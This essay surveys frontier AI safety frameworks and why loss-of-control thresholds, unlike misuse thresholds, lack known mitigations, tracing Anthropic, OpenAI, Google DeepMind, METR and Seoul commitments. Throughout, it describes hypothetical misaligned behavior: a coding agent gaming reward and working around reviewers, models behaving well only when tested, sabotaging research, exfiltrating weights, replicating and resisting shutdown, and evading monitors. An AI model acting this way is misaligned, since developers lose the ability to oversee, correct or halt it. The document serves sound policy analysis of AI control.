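# Missing mitigations once an AI loss-of-control threshold is crossed

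## Why loss-of-control thresholds are harder to answer than misuse thresholds

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer sets out which abilities of its models it regards as dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued the first detailed ones between late 2023 and mid-2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, reports that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

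The core of these documents is a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. The condition is a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that triggers a required response. Mitigations, or safeguards, are any measures that lower the chance or severity of harm.

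The primer considers at length a model whose advice would give someone a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. In that case, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, so that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

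This is a misuse threshold, because the harm comes from people using the model. A loss-of-control threshold concerns harm from the model itself, when its developers cannot reliably stop or correct it, and there it is much less clear what Y should be. Holden Karnofsky (2024) tried to match mitigations to thresholds in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. For the weapons thresholds, he thought the risk would stay low if developers could make models that users cannot trick into helping and could strongly protect the weights. For a model able to automate AI research, he also wanted "assurance against rogue AI", meaning a strong plan for avoiding, detecting or countering power-seeking behavior by the model. He conceded that nobody knew how or when this could be done reliably. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, but this admission does not favor the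 industry.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is a user who deliberately instructs the model to do harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the model itself, which pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. They give the example of a coding system that is rewarded each time one of its changes goes live. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, and once it has wider permissions it works around its reviewers. Their definition of misalignment excludes simple mistakes and requires that the cause of the bad output lie in the model or its training. They make no claim about whether the model is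 conscious.

Misalignment might lead to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible.

A narrower definition is more useful for a company deciding what to do on a given day. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation and nuclear safety to internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model it built, whether or not it ever releases the model. The paper defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or release process in time to prevent serious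 harm. On this definition, a stop button that works too slowly to prevent that harm has failed. Control can also be lost without any dramatic event, as exceptions to the rules pile up, reviewers fall behind the volume of machine-written code, and tests that the model wrote become the standard for judging its later work.

AI control is a set of techniques, such as monitoring and restricted access, meant to keep a model's actions safe even if the model is misaligned. Shah and colleagues borrow the approach from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider.

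### When the adversary is a person outside

To misuse the weapons model, an attacker must reach it, get a useful answer out of it, and turn that answer into something physical. A developer can put an obstacle at each step. It can check who its customers are and reserve risky functions for vetted ones. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and run classifiers (programs that score text for danger) over requests and answers. Weight security keeps attackers from bypassing these measures, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with some further training. An attacker who gets past all this still needs materials and a laboratory, and a DNA-synthesis firm can turn down an order.

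The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey that an industry body of leading developers published in June 2025, sorts the available measures into five families and admits weaknesses in all the technical ones:

- **Limiting capability.** Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a model unlearn it later. But the same biology serves vaccine research, a model may piece together what the filter removed, and a little retraining can bring unlearned knowledge back.
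- **Behavioral alignment.** This is training a model to refuse harmful requests and keep to its intended goals. A few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it, and cleverly worded requests ("jailbreaks") get past it.
- **Detection and intervention.** Classifiers, human reviewers and probes that read a model's internal activity all belong here. Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak. Probes are cheap, but they generally need retraining for each new model and may miss unfamiliar cases.
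- **Access control.** Developers can verify users, release a model in stages, and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited network, files and tools.
- **Support for outside defenses.** Developers can help others to watch for pathogens in wastewater, for instance, or to screen DNA orders.

None of these is sufficient alone, so developers combine them. This makes sense against misuse, because an attacker has to get past several different obstacles in a row.

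Far fewer of the misuse mitigations apply to misalignment. The Frontier Model Forum regards detection as useful against both risks, and sandboxing and permissions as especially relevant to a misaligned model, but user verification does not apply. The only outside defenses left are information sharing and support for research, which are less concrete than DNA screening. Behavioral alignment is one of several layers of defense against misuse, but in a misaligned model that layer has by definition already failed. The Forum acknowledged that the field had no reliable way to measure whether alignment training works, so a developer may not find out that it has failed.

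Misuse safeguards are also easier to test. A developer can ask its own staff or outside specialists to play the attacker, give them advantages that a real attacker would lack, and see how far they get. These testers are a fair stand-in for malicious users because both are people typing requests into a system.

### When the model is the source

A misaligned model starts out past most of these obstacles. It already runs on the company's machines, and if it works as a coding or research agent, it may be able to change the company's software, including the software that trains and tests its successors. The person giving it instructions may be an honest engineer with an ordinary task, in which case refusing harmful requests and turning away malicious customers would not help.

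The danger from misalignment also begins earlier than the danger from public misuse. Testing a model just before release is early enough to address misuse by the public, who have no access until then. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains that this is too late for misalignment, because a model could sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out of the company during internal use, and possibly even during training. METR later ran a trial assessment of whole companies and the agents working inside them, and concluded in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that repeating such assessments periodically looked much more promising for misalignment than judging one model at its launch.

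A capability threshold is also a weaker measure of loss-of-control risk than of misuse risk. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must combine for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the model the opportunity. A capability threshold measures only the first. That is nearly enough for misuse, because the developer can plan on the basis that some people would use a biological weapon. For loss of control, the propensity is a property of the model. It may differ between versions, and nobody can yet measure it well. A company that crosses the threshold will therefore have trouble telling whether it faces a grave danger or none at all.

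Testing directly for the propensity is unreliable because models increasingly recognize tests and can behave well while they last. A good result may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognized the test. In a misuse test, the attacker is separate from the model, so the testers at least know that the attack was a real attempt. Developers can do something similar for misalignment by instructing or training a copy of the model to attempt harm and checking whether the safeguards hold. But this tests the safeguards only against the best attack the testers could elicit, and a misaligned model might have a better one.

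What this does to the "then" half of the promise is easiest to see through safety cases, structured and evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Shah and colleagues describe two for misuse. Either the model lacks the dangerous ability, or it has the ability and testers have shown that the safeguards keep people away from it. When a model crosses the threshold the first argument expires and the second takes over. For misalignment they list four:

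- The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought in April 2025 that this held for the models of the day but might soon stop holding, and a model that crosses the threshold has lost it by definition.
- Training gave the model the right aims. It is hard to show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet.
- Researchers understand the model's inner workings well enough to certify it. They judged the field to be far from that.
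- Overseers would notice a harmful action and stop it in time. This is AI control.

So the developer's best argument stops working when it is needed, and its replacement depends on a field that Bengio and colleagues still called nascent in February 2026.

Experience also offers little help. Analysts who model cyberattacks can break an attack into standard steps and use decades of records to quantify each one. Carlucci and colleagues found that every stage of this method fails for loss of control, since there is no agreed list of steps and no catastrophic case on record. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adds that loss of control can be fully observed only after it happens, when nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down. Engineers usually improve safeguards by learning from a first failure, but in this case that failure could cause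 severe harm.

### Two models compared

The table compares how the same six measures apply to two imagined models. The first can help a novice make a biological weapon and has no misaligned aims. The second can act autonomously against its developer, but nobody knows whether it would.

| Measure | Model that can help make a biological weapon | Model that can act autonomously against its developer |
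|---|---|---|
| Output filters | Block dangerous answers before the user sees them. A skilled user may still get around them. | Catch openly harmful output. Harm may instead lie in a series of actions that each look normal. |
| User screening | Keeps risky functions for vetted people. Misses false identities and vetted people who turn malicious. | Does almost nothing, because the user may be an honest employee. |
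| Weight security | Keeps thieves from running the model without safeguards. Does not govern what customers ask of it. | Makes it harder to copy the model out of the company. Does not restrict a model already running inside. |
| Monitoring | Reveals suspicious requests, so that the developer can close accounts. May miss a patient attacker. | Can reveal harmful actions. Helps only if the monitor recognizes them and someone steps in soon enough. |
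| Internal-only use | Shuts out nearly all potential attackers. Leaves employees and thieves. | Shuts out the public, which was not the source of the danger. Leaves the model with its access to company systems. |
| Halting | Ends all use. Leaves weights that a thief could take. | Ends the model's actions if it comes in time. Leaves open what would justify a restart. |

The row on internal-only use shows the sharpest contrast. Withholding a dangerous model from the public is a natural precaution, and a strong one for the weapons model. For the autonomous model, it may leave the main risk unchanged, or increase it if the company uses the unreleased model for its own research. Limiting the model's permissions during internal use would help, but that protection comes from the permissions rather than from withholding the model.

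Halting the model is the one measure that may work better against an autonomous model than against misuse. METR points out that stopping public access or internal use removes the risk from that use, but possessing the weights remains dangerous as long as someone might steal them. A terrorist who steals the weights can still use them after a halt, whereas a misaligned model can't act while nobody is running it. But the halt has to come in time, and someone must have the authority to order it. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the public record of how developers govern internal use and found descriptions of the power to pause or restrict a model, but no named person or team to exercise it. They note that such a person may exist inside the companies.

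*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a careful person in 2020 might have written the threshold "AI exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". It argues that models have now met or nearly met this threshold, and that companies should pause because nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate. The threshold is the weak point of the argument, because deceptive-looking behavior in a laboratory is evidence of a model's propensity but little evidence of whether it could do serious damage. The inference from "no known mitigation" to "pause" is harder to fault, because if-then commitments have required it from the start.

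### How far the contrast holds

Misuse prevention is far from solved. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment primer described reliable refusal as an open problem and said jailbreaks could get a model to cooperate on nearly any task. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in April 2026 that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. A developer that publishes its model's weights also gives up most of the safeguards in the left-hand column of the table at once. But developers at least know what kind of measure misuse calls for and can find out roughly how well it works.

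Misuse and loss of control also overlap. A misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, and Shah and colleagues would use safeguards against both misuse and misalignment in that case. Theft also combines the two risks, even if the model isn't misaligned at the start, because the thief can run it without monitoring or a sandbox. Weight security therefore matters for both thresholds, though it cannot by itself address loss of control.

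A remedy for one risk sometimes worsens the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the example of alignment techniques that make a system follow instructions but leave it poorly defended against harmful ones. Such a system is safer from its developer's point of view but also more useful to a criminal. According to the same paper, making a model less able to act on its own plausibly lowers the risk from misalignment and raises the risk from misuse.

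The best reason to doubt that loss-of-control thresholds are harder to answer is that a developer has powers over its own model that it will never have over people who might misuse it. It owns the hardware, can log everything the model does, and can give each copy only the tools its task requires. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more specialized work than human employees, which would allow much tighter limits on what each system can access. Some experts who think loss of control is implausible similarly expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior before it matters. They may be right, but these powers don't help much unless the company uses them, and each one makes the model slower or less useful. A model restricted enough to be safe regardless of its aims may be of little use for the research the company built it to do.

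## The first policies promise to stop, 2023–2024

In the earliest frontier safety frameworks, developers promised to stop if a model became more dangerous than their safeguards could handle. METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general design in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023). A responsible scaling policy states what level of capability a developer can handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or scaling (making them more capable) until the protections improve.

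METR wanted such a policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. As part of the response, the developer should be prepared to pause further capability work if a model passes the limits and the developer cannot quickly improve its protections.

In METR's examples, much of the response to danger from the model itself, rather than from its user, was to stop. For a model that could help make biological weapons, METR relied on the two misuse safeguards already described, limits on use and weight security. A developer without limits on use should not deploy the model, even internally. A developer without weight security should protect the weights as well as it can and not build more such models until its security is good enough.

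The next example was a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning it could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. METR thought such systems might grow to millions of copies and, with even a few people's support, become impractical to shut down. The safeguard was again security, now to prevent the model as well as thieves from taking its weights. In the longer run, developers might instead rely on assurance that the model was aligned. A developer with neither security nor that assurance could confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause development, or do both.

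METR could not name a safeguard for a model that could cause human extinction, or for one that could automate AI research and so quickly lead to such a model. Adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and nobody could predict how long those would take. A policy might therefore commit the developer to an indefinite pause. METR let each developer decide who would order the pause, and asked that outsiders be able to check whether the developer was keeping its commitments.

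### Anthropic leaves a level blank

Anthropic (2023) had put its own policy into effect a week earlier, on September 19, with advice from ARC Evals. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

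A model would meet Anthropic's autonomy threshold if it passed half of a set of tasks that each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. It would pass a task by succeeding once in ten tries. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts better methods, and every three months to catch later improvements. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that training would not reach that point between tests.

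If a test went off and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and carry on. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate, with three possible outcomes:

- The test had been too cautious. Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and continue.
- The model really was close to the next level. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
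- The model had already passed the next level. Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic itself concluded that following the scheme meant pausing, or delaying releases, whenever it could scale faster than it could comply. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

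The ASL-3 safeguards were fairly specific. They included security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to defeat, testing by world-class experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model, and monitored logs of internal use. Most of them addressed misuse and theft, because Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model unlikely to survive on its own or to get past even simple security. It expected that to change at ASL-4, where a model might be able to replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know the right measures for such a model, so the first level at which the model itself was a serious threat had no safeguards.

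Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. By then, it specifically had to define the dangerous capabilities and provide tests for their warning signs. It set no separate date for the safeguards, which only had to exist before training went past the threshold.

The policy also did not name anyone with the power to order a pause. A Responsible Scaling Officer would make sure the company kept its commitments and would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. The board had to approve every change to the policy, after consulting the trust. Restarting near ASL-4 required a new section of the policy, so the board in effect controlled the restart.

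### OpenAI bars further development at the top level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded each model before and after mitigations. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade after mitigations was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below.

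OpenAI classed a model as critical for autonomy if it could survive and replicate profitably in the outside world with minimal instruction, copy itself out despite the security measures of the time, or conduct AI research entirely on its own. This was effectively a loss-of-control threshold, though OpenAI did not call it one. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to escape or replicate would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down, while one that could automate research might set off a runaway process of self-improvement.

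A threshold defined partly by a model's ability to escape comes late. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but thought it set the thresholds too high for critical risk in general and for high risk in autonomy. OpenAI's rule partly addressed this because a forecast could also trigger it, though that works only if the forecasts are good. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and predict that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing that model until it has mitigations in place.

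The bar on development also had exceptions for work that made a model safer and for capabilities work that OpenAI could "reasonably assure" itself was safe. For a critical model, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-level tasks without explicit instruction, but it didn't describe what such evidence would look like. Its example mitigations were tighter compartmentalization, access for trusted users only, refusals, removal of dangerous training data and warnings to distribution partners. Nearly all of these protect against people rather than the model itself. The framework therefore left much the same gap as Anthropic's, but the gap was harder to see because every level had a definition and a rule.

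OpenAI's restriction on deployment had another gap because it defined deployment as release for external impact. A model graded high for autonomy could not be released to the public, but the company could still use it internally. METR and Anthropic both counted internal use as deployment. As the previous section explained, much of the danger from a misaligned model comes from internal use.

OpenAI was clearer than Anthropic about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a deputy would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. The advisory group could not block a decision by withholding its advice. OpenAI instructed the group to recommend the least disruptive measures that safety allowed, and a pause only as a last resort.

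Neither policy is still in force. OpenAI replaced its framework in 2025, and Anthropic replaced its promise to pause in early 2026.

### The promise becomes international

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) extended the promise to sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the risk left after mitigations would stay below them. If no mitigation could keep the risk that low, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

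This is the plainest statement of the rule from the period. It applies whether a safeguard has yet to be invented or a company has failed to install it, and it doesn't assume that the halt will be short. But companies could easily escape it. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judged for themselves whether they had crossed them. They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly. The commitments were voluntary and specified no penalty. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds, which might in time have reduced the companies' discretion.

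Two months before Seoul, a group of scientists had tried a different kind of rule. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together experts from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing, listed things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
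- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

The statement requires developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross these lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A developer that cannot show this may not proceed. The statement prescribes no particular safeguard for any of the lines. This approach suits a danger for which nobody knows the right safeguard, because a developer can't satisfy the rule by working through a list of measures that may not be enough.

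It is hard to show that a system stays within the red lines. The line on deception is meant to keep the tests for the other four reliable, but a system that had crossed it would be the hardest to catch. Enforcement was also a long way off. The scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials who met the group were enthusiastic about the statement, but this did not give any regulator the power to stop a training run.

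### Why the safeguards could wait

The main published defense of committing first and working out the safeguards later came from Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023. He argued that researching every threshold, test and safeguard thoroughly could take years, during which models would keep improving and prevention might become harder or impossible. He also argued that companies were scaling up without waiting for a consensus on the risks, so they should not wait for one before committing to safeguards.

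In his Carnegie Endowment primer, he added that people with opposite expectations can agree on a conditional promise. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the promise to bring safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive will expect little more than some extra testing. The promise also gives a company a deadline to plan around. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

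Karnofsky also thought the commitments could be useful without perfect foresight, because many threats call for the same safeguards. His example was securing model weights, which cannot address loss of control on its own.

In *We're Not Ready*, a post from October 2023, he put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent and thought that adequate protection in that time was unrealistic. It would need alignment breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, so even decades of preparation might not be enough. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, there would have been a global pause backed by regulation. He supported conditional pauses partly because far more people might accept them. He also feared that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce only a partial one, perhaps limited to some countries or to large training runs, and that the race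 would be faster once it ended.

One of the idea's leading advocates thought it quite possible that the dangerous capabilities would arrive well before the safeguards. In that case, a company that kept its promise would have to stop for a long time.

### A pause or nothing

In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in December 2023, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 an IOU. On this reading, if Anthropic needed the missing rules before it had written them, it would have to shut down until it had. Mowshowitz approved of that but wanted at least a hard upper bound for ASL-4 immediately. Mowshowitz also worried that the company could too easily dismiss an alarm by declaring the test overcautious, but conceded that people will avoid setting off an alarm that nobody can cancel.

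Others thought the whole approach promised too much. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that the name "responsible scaling policy" implies that responsible scaling is clearly possible. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos proposed renaming the documents "voluntary safety commitments." He argued that "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name if a policy could not rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction.

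A dispute in the comments under Karnofsky's post came closest to the central problem. One reader had complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. A defender replied that the conditions for pausing were in bold on the second page, but another reader pointed out that the quoted passages still gave no length or restart conditions. Both sides were partly right. As the restart condition for ASL-3, the policy gave a list of measures that Anthropic could implement and others could criticize, but for ASL-4 Anthropic first had to write the list.

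A promise to stop until unspecified safeguards are in place therefore means a pause of unknown length if the company will accept only safeguards that work and none exist. If the company can accept whatever safeguards it has ready, the promise requires almost nothing. The company would have to choose between these standards during the pause, while its competitors continued development.

Some of the texts also allowed exceptions because of competitors. METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if its competitors posed unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's narrower exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and required consultation with governments.

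Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the policies' design, made a more modest claim for them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He argued that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduces risk, because it makes the missing protections urgent and makes a pause more likely if they don't come quickly enough. That may well be right, and it answers the charge that the policies were worthless, but not the objection as it applies to loss of control, because making a pause more likely falls well short of promising one. Christiano, Karnofsky and METR agreed that voluntary commitments could not replace regulation.

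### Safety cases as a way to fill the blank

A developer can say what it would have to prove before going on, even if it cannot yet name the right safeguards. Anthropic's policy began to do this with its guesses about what ASL-4 would require. These included security that could stop a state from stealing the model even with help from many employees and the model itself, automatic monitoring of all use with alarms that trigger a shutdown, and outside audits. Anthropic also wanted enough progress in safety research to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try, on their own initiative, to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe. In the same policy, Anthropic acknowledged that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally not possible in 2023.

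Buhl and colleagues turned this kind of requirement into a general proposal in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (October 2024). AI developers would have to make a safety case, an argument that their systems were safe enough. Safety cases were already common in aviation and nuclear power. Companies could use them in their own decisions, and governments could require them.

With safety cases, policy writers no longer have to predict which safeguards will work, because the developer can choose any combination it can defend. Where a rule requires a safety case before work continues, the explicit default is that a developer that can't make the argument has to stop. But someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and a standard format does not supply the missing evidence. Buhl and colleagues thought more work was necessary before safety cases could substantively inform decisions.

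## Company frameworks name misalignment and leave the response open, 2025–2026

Between February 2025 and April 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta rewrote their frameworks to explicitly address models that might act against their developers, and xAI adopted a numerical limit on how often its models may lie. The companies described the danger in more detail than before, but they made less progress on what a developer should do when a model crosses the threshold and nobody knows of a safeguard that works, a question Anthropic had left open in 2023.

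### Google DeepMind's three versions

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated February 4, 2025, has a section on "deceptive alignment", the company's term for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The section largely replaced a threshold for autonomy in the original framework of May 2024. The company set two thresholds for deceptive alignment but took no position on how likely it was.

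A model reaches level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that, without further mitigations, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its working notes.

Google DeepMind's mitigation for level 1 is an automated monitor that would read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs that it was scheming against its overseers. For level 2, the mitigation column contains only "Future work" and a note that research is under way.

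This gap follows from how the company defined level 2. It expected developers to argue either that a model could not substantially undermine human control, or that monitoring would catch it if it tried. A model reaches level 2 when neither argument holds, which is also when the only named mitigation stops working. Version 2.0 also had a general provision that if the available mitigations might not be sufficient, the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold until adequate ones could be applied. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would approve the plan.

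Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released on September 22, kept both levels almost word for word but called them exploratory and "intended for illustration only". For that reason, the company attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to them, meaning conditions under which it will accept a model's remaining risk and carry on. Without these criteria, the framework commits the company to no particular response when a model crosses the threshold. The company also changed its description of monitoring from "an effective mitigation" in February to "one possible mitigation". It removed the sentence about putting work on hold and replaced the councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

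Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was stricter about models that speed up AI research. It set one threshold for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The company acknowledged that such abilities might indicate that a model is better able to undermine human control. Version 3.0 required an approved safety case before large-scale internal use of these models, whereas version 2.0 had required one only before general public release. This addressed one of the main weaknesses of the early policies, but the company could keep developing a model without an approved case.

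In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous governance. But at least one definition became vaguer. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, and version 3.0 dropped the number.

Google DeepMind partly reversed course in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17. The old level 1 became the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, which now has rules for accepting risk. When a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. It may approve those uses, or a public release, if mitigations have reduced the risk to an acceptable level or if the model is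 very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

Crossing the threshold therefore has consequences again, an improvement on version 3.0. But approval based on propensity depends on a property that nobody can yet measure well, as the first section explained. Google DeepMind also placed the threshold in a new lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe", which is odd for a model that might significantly undermine human control. The company does not require a safety case in that tier.

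Version 3.1 of the framework removes Level 2 without mentioning it in the list of changes. The company may expect the research thresholds to cover a model that can't be monitored reliably, since they still require a safety case. But a model could reach that point before it could replace a research team, and version 3.1 has no threshold for that case.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the update an improvement overall but describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgment. The governance section is one paragraph long and names no decision-making body. Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as its latest in July 2026.

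### OpenAI keeps a halt at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) replaced the four risk grades of 2023 with two capability thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan a release.

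OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the category closest to loss of control. A model is High in self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI feared that progress this fast would overwhelm its oversight, including its ability to keep control of the system itself.

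In all three categories, OpenAI's response to a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the plainest halt rule in the four companies' frameworks, and it states the halt as a requirement. But in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard, so it would have to decide during the halt what would allow development to resume. OpenAI kept its 2023 decision-making arrangements.

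OpenAI's requirements at the High level, just below Critical, differ between cybersecurity and self-improvement. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that could get around sandboxes and monitoring might undermine the company's defenses against every other risk. For a model rated High in self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls, though a separate provision requires a report on misalignment safeguards if the model can also carry out a long harmful operation without human direction.

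OpenAI also weakened its rule on escape. In 2023, the ability to survive and replicate outside the company was enough to make a model Critical. In 2025, OpenAI moved this ability to a list of research topics because it thought the threat models were too immature. If a model can replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, the listed response is to turn the topic into a tracked category, so OpenAI would begin setting a threshold only once the danger was apparent.

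### Five arguments for a model that might be misaligned

OpenAI listed five claims it could use to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Every plausible known route to that harm must be adequately covered by one or more of these claims.

- Lack of autonomous capability: the model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own. The evidence would come from capability tests.
- Value alignment: the model applies human values in unfamiliar situations without instructions, and has shown very little sign of deception or scheming. Testers would try to provoke harmful behavior, and staff would look for failures in records of past use.
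- Instruction alignment: the model understands and follows even vague instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm. OpenAI would look for consistent obedience in large-scale use or realistic tests.
- Reliable and robust system oversight: people and other AI systems detect harmful actions and prevent them. Testers would play the part of a hostile model, or train one, to see whether the overseers caught it.
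- System architecture: the model lacks the access, permissions or persistence it would need to do the harm. Testers would try to break the restrictions.

OpenAI's list is similar to the four arguments that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out in the same month, but OpenAI listed restricted access separately and left out certifying a model by examining its inner workings. The list is reasonable for a model at the High level, the only level for which OpenAI gave examples of safeguards and tests.

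Much less of it would hold at the Critical level of self-improvement. A superhuman research agent plainly has autonomous capability, and strictly limiting its access would defeat much of the purpose of building it. Both alignment claims depend heavily on the absence of observed misbehavior, which is weak evidence if the model can recognize a test. Oversight remains, but OpenAI says it treats this level as Critical because its oversight might no longer be sufficient.

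*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the new version clearly better than the old one, largely because it took misalignment during internal use seriously. But it judged the framework "totally inadequate" for misalignment and complained that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. That omission matters because all five claims are matters of degree. Monitors that catch 90 percent and 99.99 percent of harmful actions both support the claim about oversight, but perhaps only the second is good enough.

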